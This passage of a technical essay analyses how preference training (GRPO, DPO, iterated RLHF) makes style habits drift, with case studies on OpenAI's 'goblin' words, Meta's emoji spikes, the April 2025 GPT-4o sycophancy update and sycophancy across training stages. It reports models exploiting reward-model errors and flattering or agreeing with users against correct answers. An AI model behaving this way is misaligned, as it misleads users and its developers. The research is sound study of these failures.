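Once a model always corrects a certain false belief, none of its responses agree with that belief, so preference training has no such agreement to reinforce. Sycophancy about facts should therefore grow before quality saturates rather than after.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

In the closed-form solution, small differences in reward have small effects unless β is small. One of the most common training methods, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), treats them differently. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, scores them, and computes each answer's advantage:

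$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation means that only the relative spacing of the scores matters. Four answers that score 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as four answers that score 2, 3, 4 and 5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference in scores.

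In the three-answer example, an early group might contain two wrong answers, a plain correct one and a decorated correct one. The decorated answer's advantage is then 0.36 higher than the plain one's. A late group might contain two plain and two decorated answers, all correct. The rewards of plain and decorated answers still differ by 0.2, but their advantages differ by 2, more than five times the difference in the early group. Without the division, the difference would be 0.2 in both groups. GRPO's normalization is therefore one way saturation can increase the push toward style in absolute terms, not just as a share of the movement.

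Even the size of the bonus stops mattering. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyzes agents trained on a task reward plus a small extra reward, in groups where every attempt fails and so gets the same task reward. If the extra reward provides most of the remaining spread, its weight cancels out of the advantage. The same arithmetic applies when every attempt succeeds, so a heading bonus of 0.002 would affect training as much as one of 0.2. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which dividing by a group's spread keeps the sign of every advantage but weights the group by the inverse of that spread.

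Dividing by the group's standard deviation may enlarge noise instead of style. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as a true value plus an error, so the variance of the scores in a group is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors. When the true values hardly differ, the division scales the errors up to roughly unit variance. Random errors should mostly cancel over a long run, but a bonus for headings pushes in the same direction in every group.

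Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers per prompt and a learned reward model, once with the division and once without it.

| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 32.6% | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
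| Distinct answers per prompt | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved all four measures, although the confidence intervals for Arena-Hard overlap slightly. It made little difference on math problems, where an automatic check gives a reward of 1 or 0. This was expected, because those rewards contain no noise for the division to enlarge.

The results are less informative about style. Part of the improvement from training does seem to come from longer answers, but the division wasn't the reason. If it had mainly pushed the model toward longer answers, removing it should have narrowed the gap between the raw and length-adjusted win rates. That gap was 0.7 points before training, 8.3 after ordinary GRPO and 8.6 without the division. Removing the division also barely increased the number of distinct answers, so most of the loss of variety has some other cause.

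*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al.) reports the same problem in image generation, where normalization turns minimal score differences between images into an "illusory advantage" and the model then earns high scores without making better images.

Developers who leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, face a different risk on flat prompts. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained models to act over several turns and sorted the prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts. The reward's contribution to the gradient grew with this variance, while the contribution from regularization (the KL penalty and a bonus for randomness) was about the same for all prompts, so regularization dominated where rewards were nearly flat. *RAGEN-2* argues that this pushes models toward generic reasoning that ignores the details of the prompt. If that carries over to preference training,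 late updates would make answers more alike across prompts without moving them toward anything raters like.

### Over-optimization and errors among the best answers

An older explanation of why preference training goes wrong is that the learned reward is inaccurate, and it doesn't mention style. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimization using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimized against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, because harder optimization selected more answers that the small model overrated.

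Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which inaccuracies matter most. They rank a prompt's answers by true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with the reference policy's answers spread evenly along it. The learned reward puts the same answers in a possibly different order. For a given β, the KL divergence is then the same whatever the order, and the average true quality of the trained policy is

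$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)}$$

where $u$ is an answer's place in the learned order and $f^{-1}(u)$ is its true place. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows so fast that with β at 0.1, the top tenth of the learned order ends up with 63% of the probability. Mistakes near the bottom hardly matter because the policy rarely gives those answers anyway.

In their calculations, a reward that reversed the order of the best answers looked acceptable while the policy stayed close to its reference, but results got worse as the policy moved away. A reward that correctly ranked only the top 10% of answers came close to the best possible result at moderate distances from the reference.

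The formula also shows how much harm such mistakes can do. If the learned reward exactly reverses the order of the top tenth of answers, the average answer's true rank falls from 0.90 to 0.89 at a β of 0.1, and from 0.99 to 0.91 at a β of 0.01. These drops in rank mean a negligible loss of quality under true saturation, but the loss can be large under apparent saturation.

*Chasing the Tail* replaced the usual reward model with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks for each answer. Rubrics written from the prompt alone matched GPT-4.1's choice in 66% of answer pairs from a weaker model but in only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as disagreements, so the 40% partly reflects pairs of good answers that the rubrics scored equally. Refining the rubrics by comparing several pairs of excellent answers raised the 40% to 49%.

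The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics. On medical questions, the initial rubrics led to a 22% win rate against a stronger model, and rubrics refined with diverse excellent answers led to 34%. In longer runs, performance with the initial rubrics peaked early and then dropped quickly, while the refined rubrics postponed the decline. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the winners, so the win rates could partly reflect its own preferences. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts, rose from 0.30 to 0.35 and showed the same early decline in the longer runs, so the model had lost more than good formatting.

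### Where the accounts disagree

All of these accounts can explain why a model's answers might look alike late in training, but they differ in what they predict will happen among equally correct answers and whether quality will suffer.

| Account | Which answers gain | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary preference in the reward | Those with features that raters like | Unchanged, unless the feature itself helps or harms |
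| Typicality | Those the base model finds most probable | Unchanged, with less variety |
| Feedback from frequency | Those the model already gives most often | Unchanged, and the pull fades near saturation |
| Dominant regularization | Generic ones that suit many prompts | Lower where the details of the prompt matter |
| Over-optimization | Those that the reward model overrates | Rises, then falls |

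The first three explanations predict different directions of drift. If raters like headings but the starting model seldom uses them, a secondary preference will make headings more common, while feedback from frequency will make them rarer. Typicality, a pull toward text that a base model assigns high probability, should if anything work against habits like opening with "Great question!" or putting a two-sentence explanation under a heading, because most text on the web does neither. It better explains why a model keeps telling the same joke than why it adds bullet points.

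A more accurate reward model should delay over-optimization, as the refined rubrics did. But it would keep a decoration bonus that reflects what raters really prefer, so the policy would move just as far toward decoration.

The accounts can also be true of the same training run. In the runs by Park and colleagues, a secondary preference would explain why the answers kept getting longer, and over-optimization would explain why GPT-4's preference for them peaked early. To find out which matters more late in training, developers would have to check the facts in the model's answers at regular intervals. If accuracy stays level while the answers get longer and more decorated, the drift mostly reflects secondary preferences. If accuracy falls, quality had not saturated, and the reward model failed to separate the remaining good answers from the bad ones.

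## How repeated rounds compound, lock in or correct a preference

The effect of a style preference over several rounds depends largely on which model developers use as the reference policy in each round. Suppose all of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, half of them have headings, and headings add 0.2 to an answer's score. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of headings by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so one round raises the share of answers with headings from 50% to 88%.

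If developers keep the original reference model and the reward doesn't change, a second round has the same optimum, so the split stays at 88 to 12. If they make the newly trained model the reference, the second round multiplies the odds by 7.4 again.

| Rounds completed | Answers with headings, fixed reference | Answers with headings, updated reference | Pairs in which only one answer has headings, updated reference |
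|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 98.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

### What updating the reference does

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general rule. If $\pi_0$ is the original reference and each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

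$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\right)$$

If each round penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy, k rounds with a penalty of β have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/k. Three rounds at a β of 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.033. The reward is the same in every round, so the preference's effect on the policy compounds even though its weight in the reward doesn't increase.

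Developers can also use a blend of the newest and original models as the reference. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze a reference proportional to $\pi_t^{\kappa}\,\pi_0^{1-\kappa}$, where $\pi_t$ is the newest model, $\pi_0$ is the original, and κ runs from 0 (fixed) to 1 (fully updated). With a constant reward, the shift in log-odds levels off at the reward difference divided by β(1−κ) if κ is below 1, but grows without limit if κ is 1. In the headings example, a κ of 0.5 has the same long-run effect as halving β and leaves 98% of answers with headings.

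In one model of a related training method, an answer's reward is its average chance of beating a sampled alternative. If raters' preferences form a consistent ranking and the reference model is fully updated after each round, training eventually puts all the probability on the top answer. If the preferences run in a circle, training may never settle. For example, if raters prefer lists to prose, tables to lists, and prose to tables, the policy may cycle through the three formats instead of locking in one.

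To test this, the researchers built preferences from the HelpSteer scores of four answers per prompt and calculated 3,000 rounds of updates, without training a language model. In the 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking, stronger updates and a more fully updated reference brought the policy close to a single answer. Only 118 cases contained cycles, which may be partly artificial because they randomly chose which HelpSteer attribute decided each comparison.

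Updating the reference compounds whatever the reward favors, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to do it. With a fixed reference, the penalty has to be weak or the model can't improve much. In one constructed case, training under a weak penalty, or none, nearly eliminates the best answers early on, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover them. A strong penalty toward a regularly updated reference avoids this by keeping each round's changes small, and the rounds together still reach the highest reward. If that reward includes a bonus for headings, the rounds also lead the model to answers with headings.

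The β/k formula describes only the optimum, which training may not reach. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human rater. A run with β at 0.3 and repeated updates of the reference reached roughly the same learned reward as a run with β at 0.06 and a fixed reference, as the formula predicts. But the gold score was much higher with the updates. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to training settling in regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward and where the learned reward is more accurate.

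Updating the reference didn't always help. It raised a small Pythia model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a Qwen model's fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the rater, updating did slightly better than keeping the reference fixed for one model size and slightly worse for two. None of these runs collected new comparisons, so they don't test how raters would respond to the changed answers.

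### How a habit locks in

Once nearly every answer has headings, both answers in nearly every pair have them, so raters' choices give almost no information about headings. After three rounds with an updated reference, only one pair in 200 still contains an answer without headings.

Suppose raters then come to dislike headings, so that an answer loses 0.2 points for having them, and developers collect 10,000 new comparisons. If they collect them after one round, about 2,100 pairs differ in headings, enough to estimate the dislike with a standard error of roughly 0.04. If they wait until after three rounds, only about 50 pairs differ, and the standard error is 0.28, too large to reliably distinguish the dislike from zero.

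Updating the reference also makes the habit harder to correct, because the KL penalty then discourages departures from a model that already has it. If developers had kept the original reference, a reward of −0.2 for headings would cut their share to 12% in a single round. The updated reference uses headings 99.8% of the time, so the same reward needs three rounds to bring them back to an even split.

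Lock-in requires a trait that answers either have or lack, such as an opening compliment. If every answer has headings but some have two and others have nine, comparisons can still influence the number of headings. Length can't lock in as long as sampled answers differ in length.

Training can lock in a habit that no rater prefers, because it can favor whichever correct answer is already more common. In a small GRPO simulation with three equally correct answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the loss of variety became irreversible once an alternative was too rare to be sampled. Language models can probably recover more easily, because they share habits across prompts. With eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, a style that appears in 0.25% of answers would still turn up for about 200 prompts, and the model could apply what it learned there to the rest.

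*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows theoretically that when developers retrain a model only on outputs people have selected, the expected reward rises and its variance disappears. People then have no differences in reward left to select on, whether those differences were in quality or in style.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, observed this kind of convergence in a language model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO for four rounds. The model scored seven of its own answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o mini's scores for the chosen and rejected answers moved closer together until the gap was a ninth of its original size. The model's representations of the two answers also became more alike. The researchers prove that the DPO update shrinks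 toward zero as those representations converge.

This is rare direct evidence that gaps narrow over repeated rounds, but it doesn't show that quality converges faster than style, which the hypothesis also requires, because the similarity measure can't separate the two.

To preserve the training signal, the researchers used the original model's answers as the rejected ones whenever they scored lower, and took better chosen answers from a temporarily trained "future" model. This gave a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary procedure. A drawback may be that the habits of the original and future models help predict which answer is chosen, as in the two-model pairs that Curci and colleagues studied.

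Convergence didn't stop length from growing in other experiments. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's own answers to a prompt were much more alike than answers from different models. Yet training on pairs of its own answers led to an average length of 2,198 characters, compared with 1,623 when training on other models' answers. Further rounds improved benchmark scores but made answers even longer. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of training without a length penalty produced answers about three times as long as GPT-4's.

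Shen and colleagues suspect that DPO updates the model too strongly when separating two similar answers that already have high probability under the model, though they didn't isolate this as the cause. This explanation is nearly the opposite of a vanishing signal. Alternatively, small differences in length may persist in every round and all push in the same direction, so their total effect could be large even if the update from each pair is weak.

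### When fresh comparisons can reverse the drift

Repeated rounds can also correct a habit. If raters like three headings but dislike twelve, fresh comparisons will start to penalize headings once the model uses too many. This happens only if more of the trait makes an answer less attractive beyond some level, and if the samples vary enough to include answers with less of the trait for raters to choose.

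The reward model also has to learn the peak. Suppose three headings is ideal, and an answer loses 0.1 points times the square of its distance from that number. Each extra heading then adds about 0.4 points among answers with about one heading, but lowers the score by about 0.4 among answers with about five. If developers refit the reward model to the latest answers alone, it will switch from rewarding extra headings to penalizing them after the model being trained overshoots three, even if the reward model can represent only a straight line.

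Pooling old and new comparisons can delay this correction. If developers combine three early rounds centered on one heading with one late round centered on five, and the answers vary equally in each round, the best-fitting straight line still gives +0.2 points per heading. Training would then add headings even though the newest comparisons all favor fewer. A model flexible enough to learn the curve could fit both the old and new data.

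Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulated a similar situation. The policy's actions were points in ten dimensions, and their true value had a sharp peak at one location. At every step, the simulation updated the policy and then retrained a small neural network on recent actions and their true values. The policy moved toward the peak but later drifted away. Drift was especially likely when the network had too little capacity to represent the true values, and a larger network often helped.

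In that simulation, the policy did not stay at the peak even with accurate, continuing feedback, because ordinary training ignores how the policy's outputs determine the next reward model's training data. The policy can therefore exploit an error in the reward and produce data that reinforces the error. When Gauthier and colleagues added a correction that lowers the score of outputs the reward model currently overrates, the policy stayed at the peak.

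On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the correction won 63% of decided comparisons against standard training when it had access to the simulated rater's true preferences. A version that developers could use, which estimates the errors from changes in the reward model, won 55%, with ties on 374 of 817 questions. That version's small lead over standard training suggests that this feedback problem is hard to fix without knowing what raters want. The experiment doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real preference training.

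None of these experiments tested whether human raters tire of a trait. Raters are probably more likely to penalize excess within one answer than repetition across many. A rater can see that an answer has twelve headings. But if every answer opens with the same charming joke, a rater who sees only one pair may still prefer the joke, while a user who reads it every day may be sick of it. New comparisons between isolated answers would therefore reduce the excess headings but reinforce the joke.

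### Four rounds with a simulated rater

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide the most systematic test of whether new comparisons reduce over-optimization. In each of four rounds, they sampled answers to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, had a 7-billion-parameter reward model choose between the answers in place of a human, and trained a much smaller reward model on the choices. They then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against the smaller model. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

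Over-optimization fell from round to round. In the first round, the large model's score for the answers turned negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, with new comparisons and a restarted policy each time, the score stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth under every design.

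Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the comparisons from all rounds. Most of the advantage seems to come from having more data to train the reward model, rather than from information in the old comparisons that the new ones lack. A mixture of old and new comparisons no larger than one round's data did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model, as Anthropic had done in 2022, was the most reliable choice. Wolf and colleagues call this resetting the policy. It undoes earlier drift, whereas the "reference resets" in other papers carry it forward. When runs instead continued from the latest policy, which also became the new reference, they over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement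 on average, but runs that had over-optimized badly still didn't recover.

This seems to contradict Ackermann and colleagues, whose models often improved when the reference moved forward. The strength of the penalty may explain much of the difference. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, while Ackermann and colleagues used 0.2 to 0.5 in the runs with an updated reference. The reward scales may differ, but probably not by a factor of thousands. Ackermann and colleagues also trained their summary reward models on about 278,000 comparisons, while Wolf and colleagues had pooled only about 4,000 by the last round. Moving the reference is much riskier when the penalty is negligible and the reward model is poor.

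The experiment also leaves the hypothesis about secondary preferences largely untested. It treats the large reward model's scores as true quality, so if that model scores answers with headings higher, extra headings count as an improvement. The drop in over-optimization means that the small model's scores came to match the large model's more closely, including any reward for style. The policy was also so small that its answers were probably far from quality saturation.

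### OpenAI's creature words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a verbal habit that grew across released models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

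The increase in mentions of goblins was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the mentions were clearly concentrated in one personality setting. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful instructions could explain some of the difference, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure counts datasets rather than individual comparisons, and OpenAI didn't report how large the bonus was.

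Training applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also spread to answers without them. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings during training. We would expect this if training multiplied the odds of a rare word by a similar factor everywhere, so that mentions increased in both settings but remained more common in Nerdy answers. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the personality training. It didn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have tested that conclusion directly.

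OpenAI also described a loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word. The word then appears more often in the model's outputs. When developers use some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, the model becomes even more likely to use the word. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

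Reusing outputs in this way has much the same effect as updating the reference. The next model starts with the habit, so even slight additional training pressure adds to it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and use of the words fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

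For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of the data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to rely on an instruction never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

The habit came from a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage a style, not from raters breaking ties between equally good answers. The case therefore can't show that near-ties teach a reward model to favor style, or that answer quality had stopped improving. It does support the later steps in the hypothesis, because a reward for style produced an unintended habit, the habit appeared outside the setting that rewarded it, and reused outputs could have carried it into the next model.

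Fresh comparisons may not correct such a habit. OpenAI remarked that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a rater looking at one pair of answers would have had little reason to object. The users and employees who raised the alarm had seen the creatures many times.

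## Drift in length, formatting, tone and agreement

If the hypothesis is right, a model's style should drift mainly after its answer quality has leveled off, and the drift should come from raters' choices between nearly equal answers. Several projects documented drift in enough detail to check at least one of these predictions.

### Longer answers in iterative DPO

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and its run without a length penalty ended with answers nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. The first round used the two existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked highest for each prompt. In the second and third rounds, the newest model wrote both answers and a reward model with 34 billion parameters picked the winner. The newest model also became the reference policy each time, while the reward model never changed.

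| | Average length (characters) | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| After one round | about 2,060 | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| After three rounds | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| After three rounds with a length penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% |

After one round, adjusting for length lowered the win rate by less than a point. After three rounds without a penalty, the adjustment lowered it by 12 points. (The paper's text gives 12% as the adjusted win rate, but its results table shows that 12 points is the gap between the unadjusted and adjusted rates.) The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, also fell between the first round and the third.

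From the second round on, the researchers applied the penalty inside the DPO loss by adding 0.02 times the chosen answer's extra length in tokens to the margin between the two answers in each pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the margin starts at 2, as if the model already preferred that answer, and the pair's initial weight in training falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88.

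With the length penalty, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 29% to 42% to 50% over the three rounds, while answers stayed near 2,000 characters. The model therefore still had plenty of room to improve in ways other than length when answers began to grow longer in the unpenalized run. It also still made many errors, and even with the penalty, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 72% to 66%.

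The paper includes an overlong answer to the question of why the moon is visible during the day. The answer has a numbered list with bold headings, and the first item describes a full moon as "almost as luminous as the sun", though the sun is about 400,000 times brighter. In this case, the extra length gave the model more opportunity to make a mistake.

Near-ties may still have contributed. The two answers that GPT-4 ranked highest were probably close in quality, as two samples from one model often are, and a reward model scores one higher however small the difference. The researchers didn't report the quality gaps, so we can't tell how many choices were near-ties. But the reward model stayed fixed, so its preference for length can't have grown. A constant bonus for length, compounded by updating the reference, would be enough to explain the result.

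### One dataset, two very different outcomes

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, measured style in about 40,000 human comparisons and in the models trained with them. They fitted one reward model to the English comparisons, which covered general requests, science and code, and another to comparisons in 13 other languages. They then used each of these, and an older reward model, to train Llama 3.3 70B with reinforcement learning. The style figures below are averages per answer on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real user requests.

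| | Before | English reward model | Multilingual reward model | Older reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (characters) | 3,790 | 13,133 | 3,607 | 4,154 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Bold elements | 5.7 | 25.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 |
| List items | 11.0 | 29.0 | 9.6 | 18.3 |
| WildBench score | 52.5 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| Arena-Hard score | 62.4 | 87.0 | 69.8 | 80.7 |

The annotators' preference for length was modest. In the English data, preferred answers were 9% longer than rejected ones for general requests, 11% longer for science and 19% longer for code. Training on this data made answers about three and a half times as long. In the multilingual data, preferred answers were only 4% longer, and training didn't make answers longer.

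Differences between preferred and rejected answers don't predict the drift in every feature, though. In the multilingual data, preferred answers had 77% more bold elements than rejected ones, a larger gap than in any of the English subsets, but the model trained with that data used no more bold type than before.

A more informative test directly measured how often the reward models chose a correct answer over an incorrect one. Each model was about 85% accurate when both answers were concise. When the incorrect answer was longer, accuracy dropped to 60% for the English model but only to 78% for the multilingual model.

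This case counts against near-ties as the cause. Annotators of the English comparisons most often called one answer "better", a fairly strong judgment. Annotators of the multilingual comparisons gave mostly weak preferences, and their most common rating was a tie. The data with the most near-ties therefore produced the least drift. Wang and colleagues excluded pairs whose average rating was an exact tie, but "slightly better" pairs remained.

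The comparison has several confounders. Different companies supplied the two groups of annotators, and one company may have encouraged firmer judgments. Each reinforcement learning run also used the prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual run trained on other languages while the benchmarks are mostly in English. This mismatch may explain some of that run's stability.

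The multilingual run improved on every benchmark without making answers longer, so quality hadn't leveled off here either. The English run improved more, but it's hard to say how much of the difference reflects better answers, because the language models that judge these benchmarks may also give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers.

Wang and colleagues partly defend the long answers. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a text format for music, the English-trained model also supplied a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. They argue that a beginner may welcome these extras and that skipping a section is easier than asking for it. But the guide gets the apostrophe wrong, and beginners are the readers least likely to notice. In ABC notation an apostrophe raises a note by an octave, not by a semitone as the guide has it.

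### Emojis in Meta's social chat models

Average answer length stayed at about 50 to 65 tokens across the 15 model versions described in *CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta trained from Llama 3.1 to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered comparisons by differences in length and emoji count and penalized very long answers during reinforcement learning, which may have offset any pressure toward longer answers.

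Emoji use was much less stable. The share of answers containing emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12, then fell over the next three. Meta tested each new version for a week against the current one on randomly assigned users. Version 11 raised engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, by 18.2%. Version 12 lowered it by 2.9%. Both versions used many emojis, so emojis alone can't explain the decline.

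Meta attributes the failure of version 12 to over-optimization. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Meta then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

The correction in versions 13 to 15 came both from fresh comparisons and from changes Meta's staff made to the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data after seeing the emoji count and the fall in engagement. Quality as Meta defined it had not leveled off before the spike, since version 14 later brought the largest gain in the share of users who engaged, 8.8%.

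A habit can grow during training without being directly rewarded, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that raters preferred it. In a separate experiment, Meta removed every emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model might also have favored excitable wording that tends to come with emojis.

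The reward models' accuracy adds some evidence on near-ties. Older reward models did little better than chance on newer comparisons, but choices in the newest batch were about as predictable as those in the oldest once a reward model had trained on similar examples. The model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices in that month's batch of static chats, and the one trained on data up to December predicted 74.2% in the December batch.

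No reward model could have done that well on the December comparisons if they had been near-ties that annotators decided mostly at random. Near-ties can also be predictable when annotators share a taste in style, but Meta's filters should have removed some of the most obvious differences in length and emojis. The weak accuracy of older models on newer batches looks more like the result of a change in what the answers contained, or in what annotators valued, than of saturation.

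### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of drift toward agreement happened in a single update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update was meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective", so some change in tone was deliberate. It also says OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

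A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 1 point on the primary reward and trails it by 0.6 points on user feedback. If both rewards count fully, the candid answer wins by 0.4. If the primary reward counts half as much, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. Halving the quality gap between the two answers would have the same effect, so changing the weights can imitate saturation even when quality differences are as wide as ever. (OpenAI published no weights, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

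Near-ties are an unlikely cause of drift in models trained on thumbs-up ratings, because users rate one answer at a time and don't have to choose between two equally good ones. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users of Meta's characters tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a reward model trained on the ratings learned to score flattery highly. Users also rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later. Meta therefore kept these signals out of direct reinforcement learning and used them only to help select training examples.

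OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. OpenAI didn't report accuracy or sycophancy from earlier stages of training, so it is unknown whether answer quality had leveled off by then.

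### Agreement before, during and after preference training

Some developers of open models publish a copy after each training stage, so researchers can see more closely when behavior changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for three kinds of sycophancy. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under increasingly elaborate rebuttals. Another measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured habits such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise in response to requests for personal advice.

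The table gives each score after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the released model.

| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53% → 48% → 43% | 61% → 64% → 68% | 51% → 45% → 46% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 92% → 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% → 94% | 85% → 92% → 94% |
| Social sycophancy | 77% → 74% → 75% | 84% → 88% → 87% | 75% → 74% → 74% |

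Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before any comparison of answers had directly influenced these models. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came in the final stage, when automatic checks determined the reward and no rater chose between answers.

Raters may still have had an indirect influence. Developers often use other models to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and those models have usually been through preference training. A new model could learn a tendency to agree by imitating these examples, much as the creature words could have passed from one OpenAI model to the next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this route.

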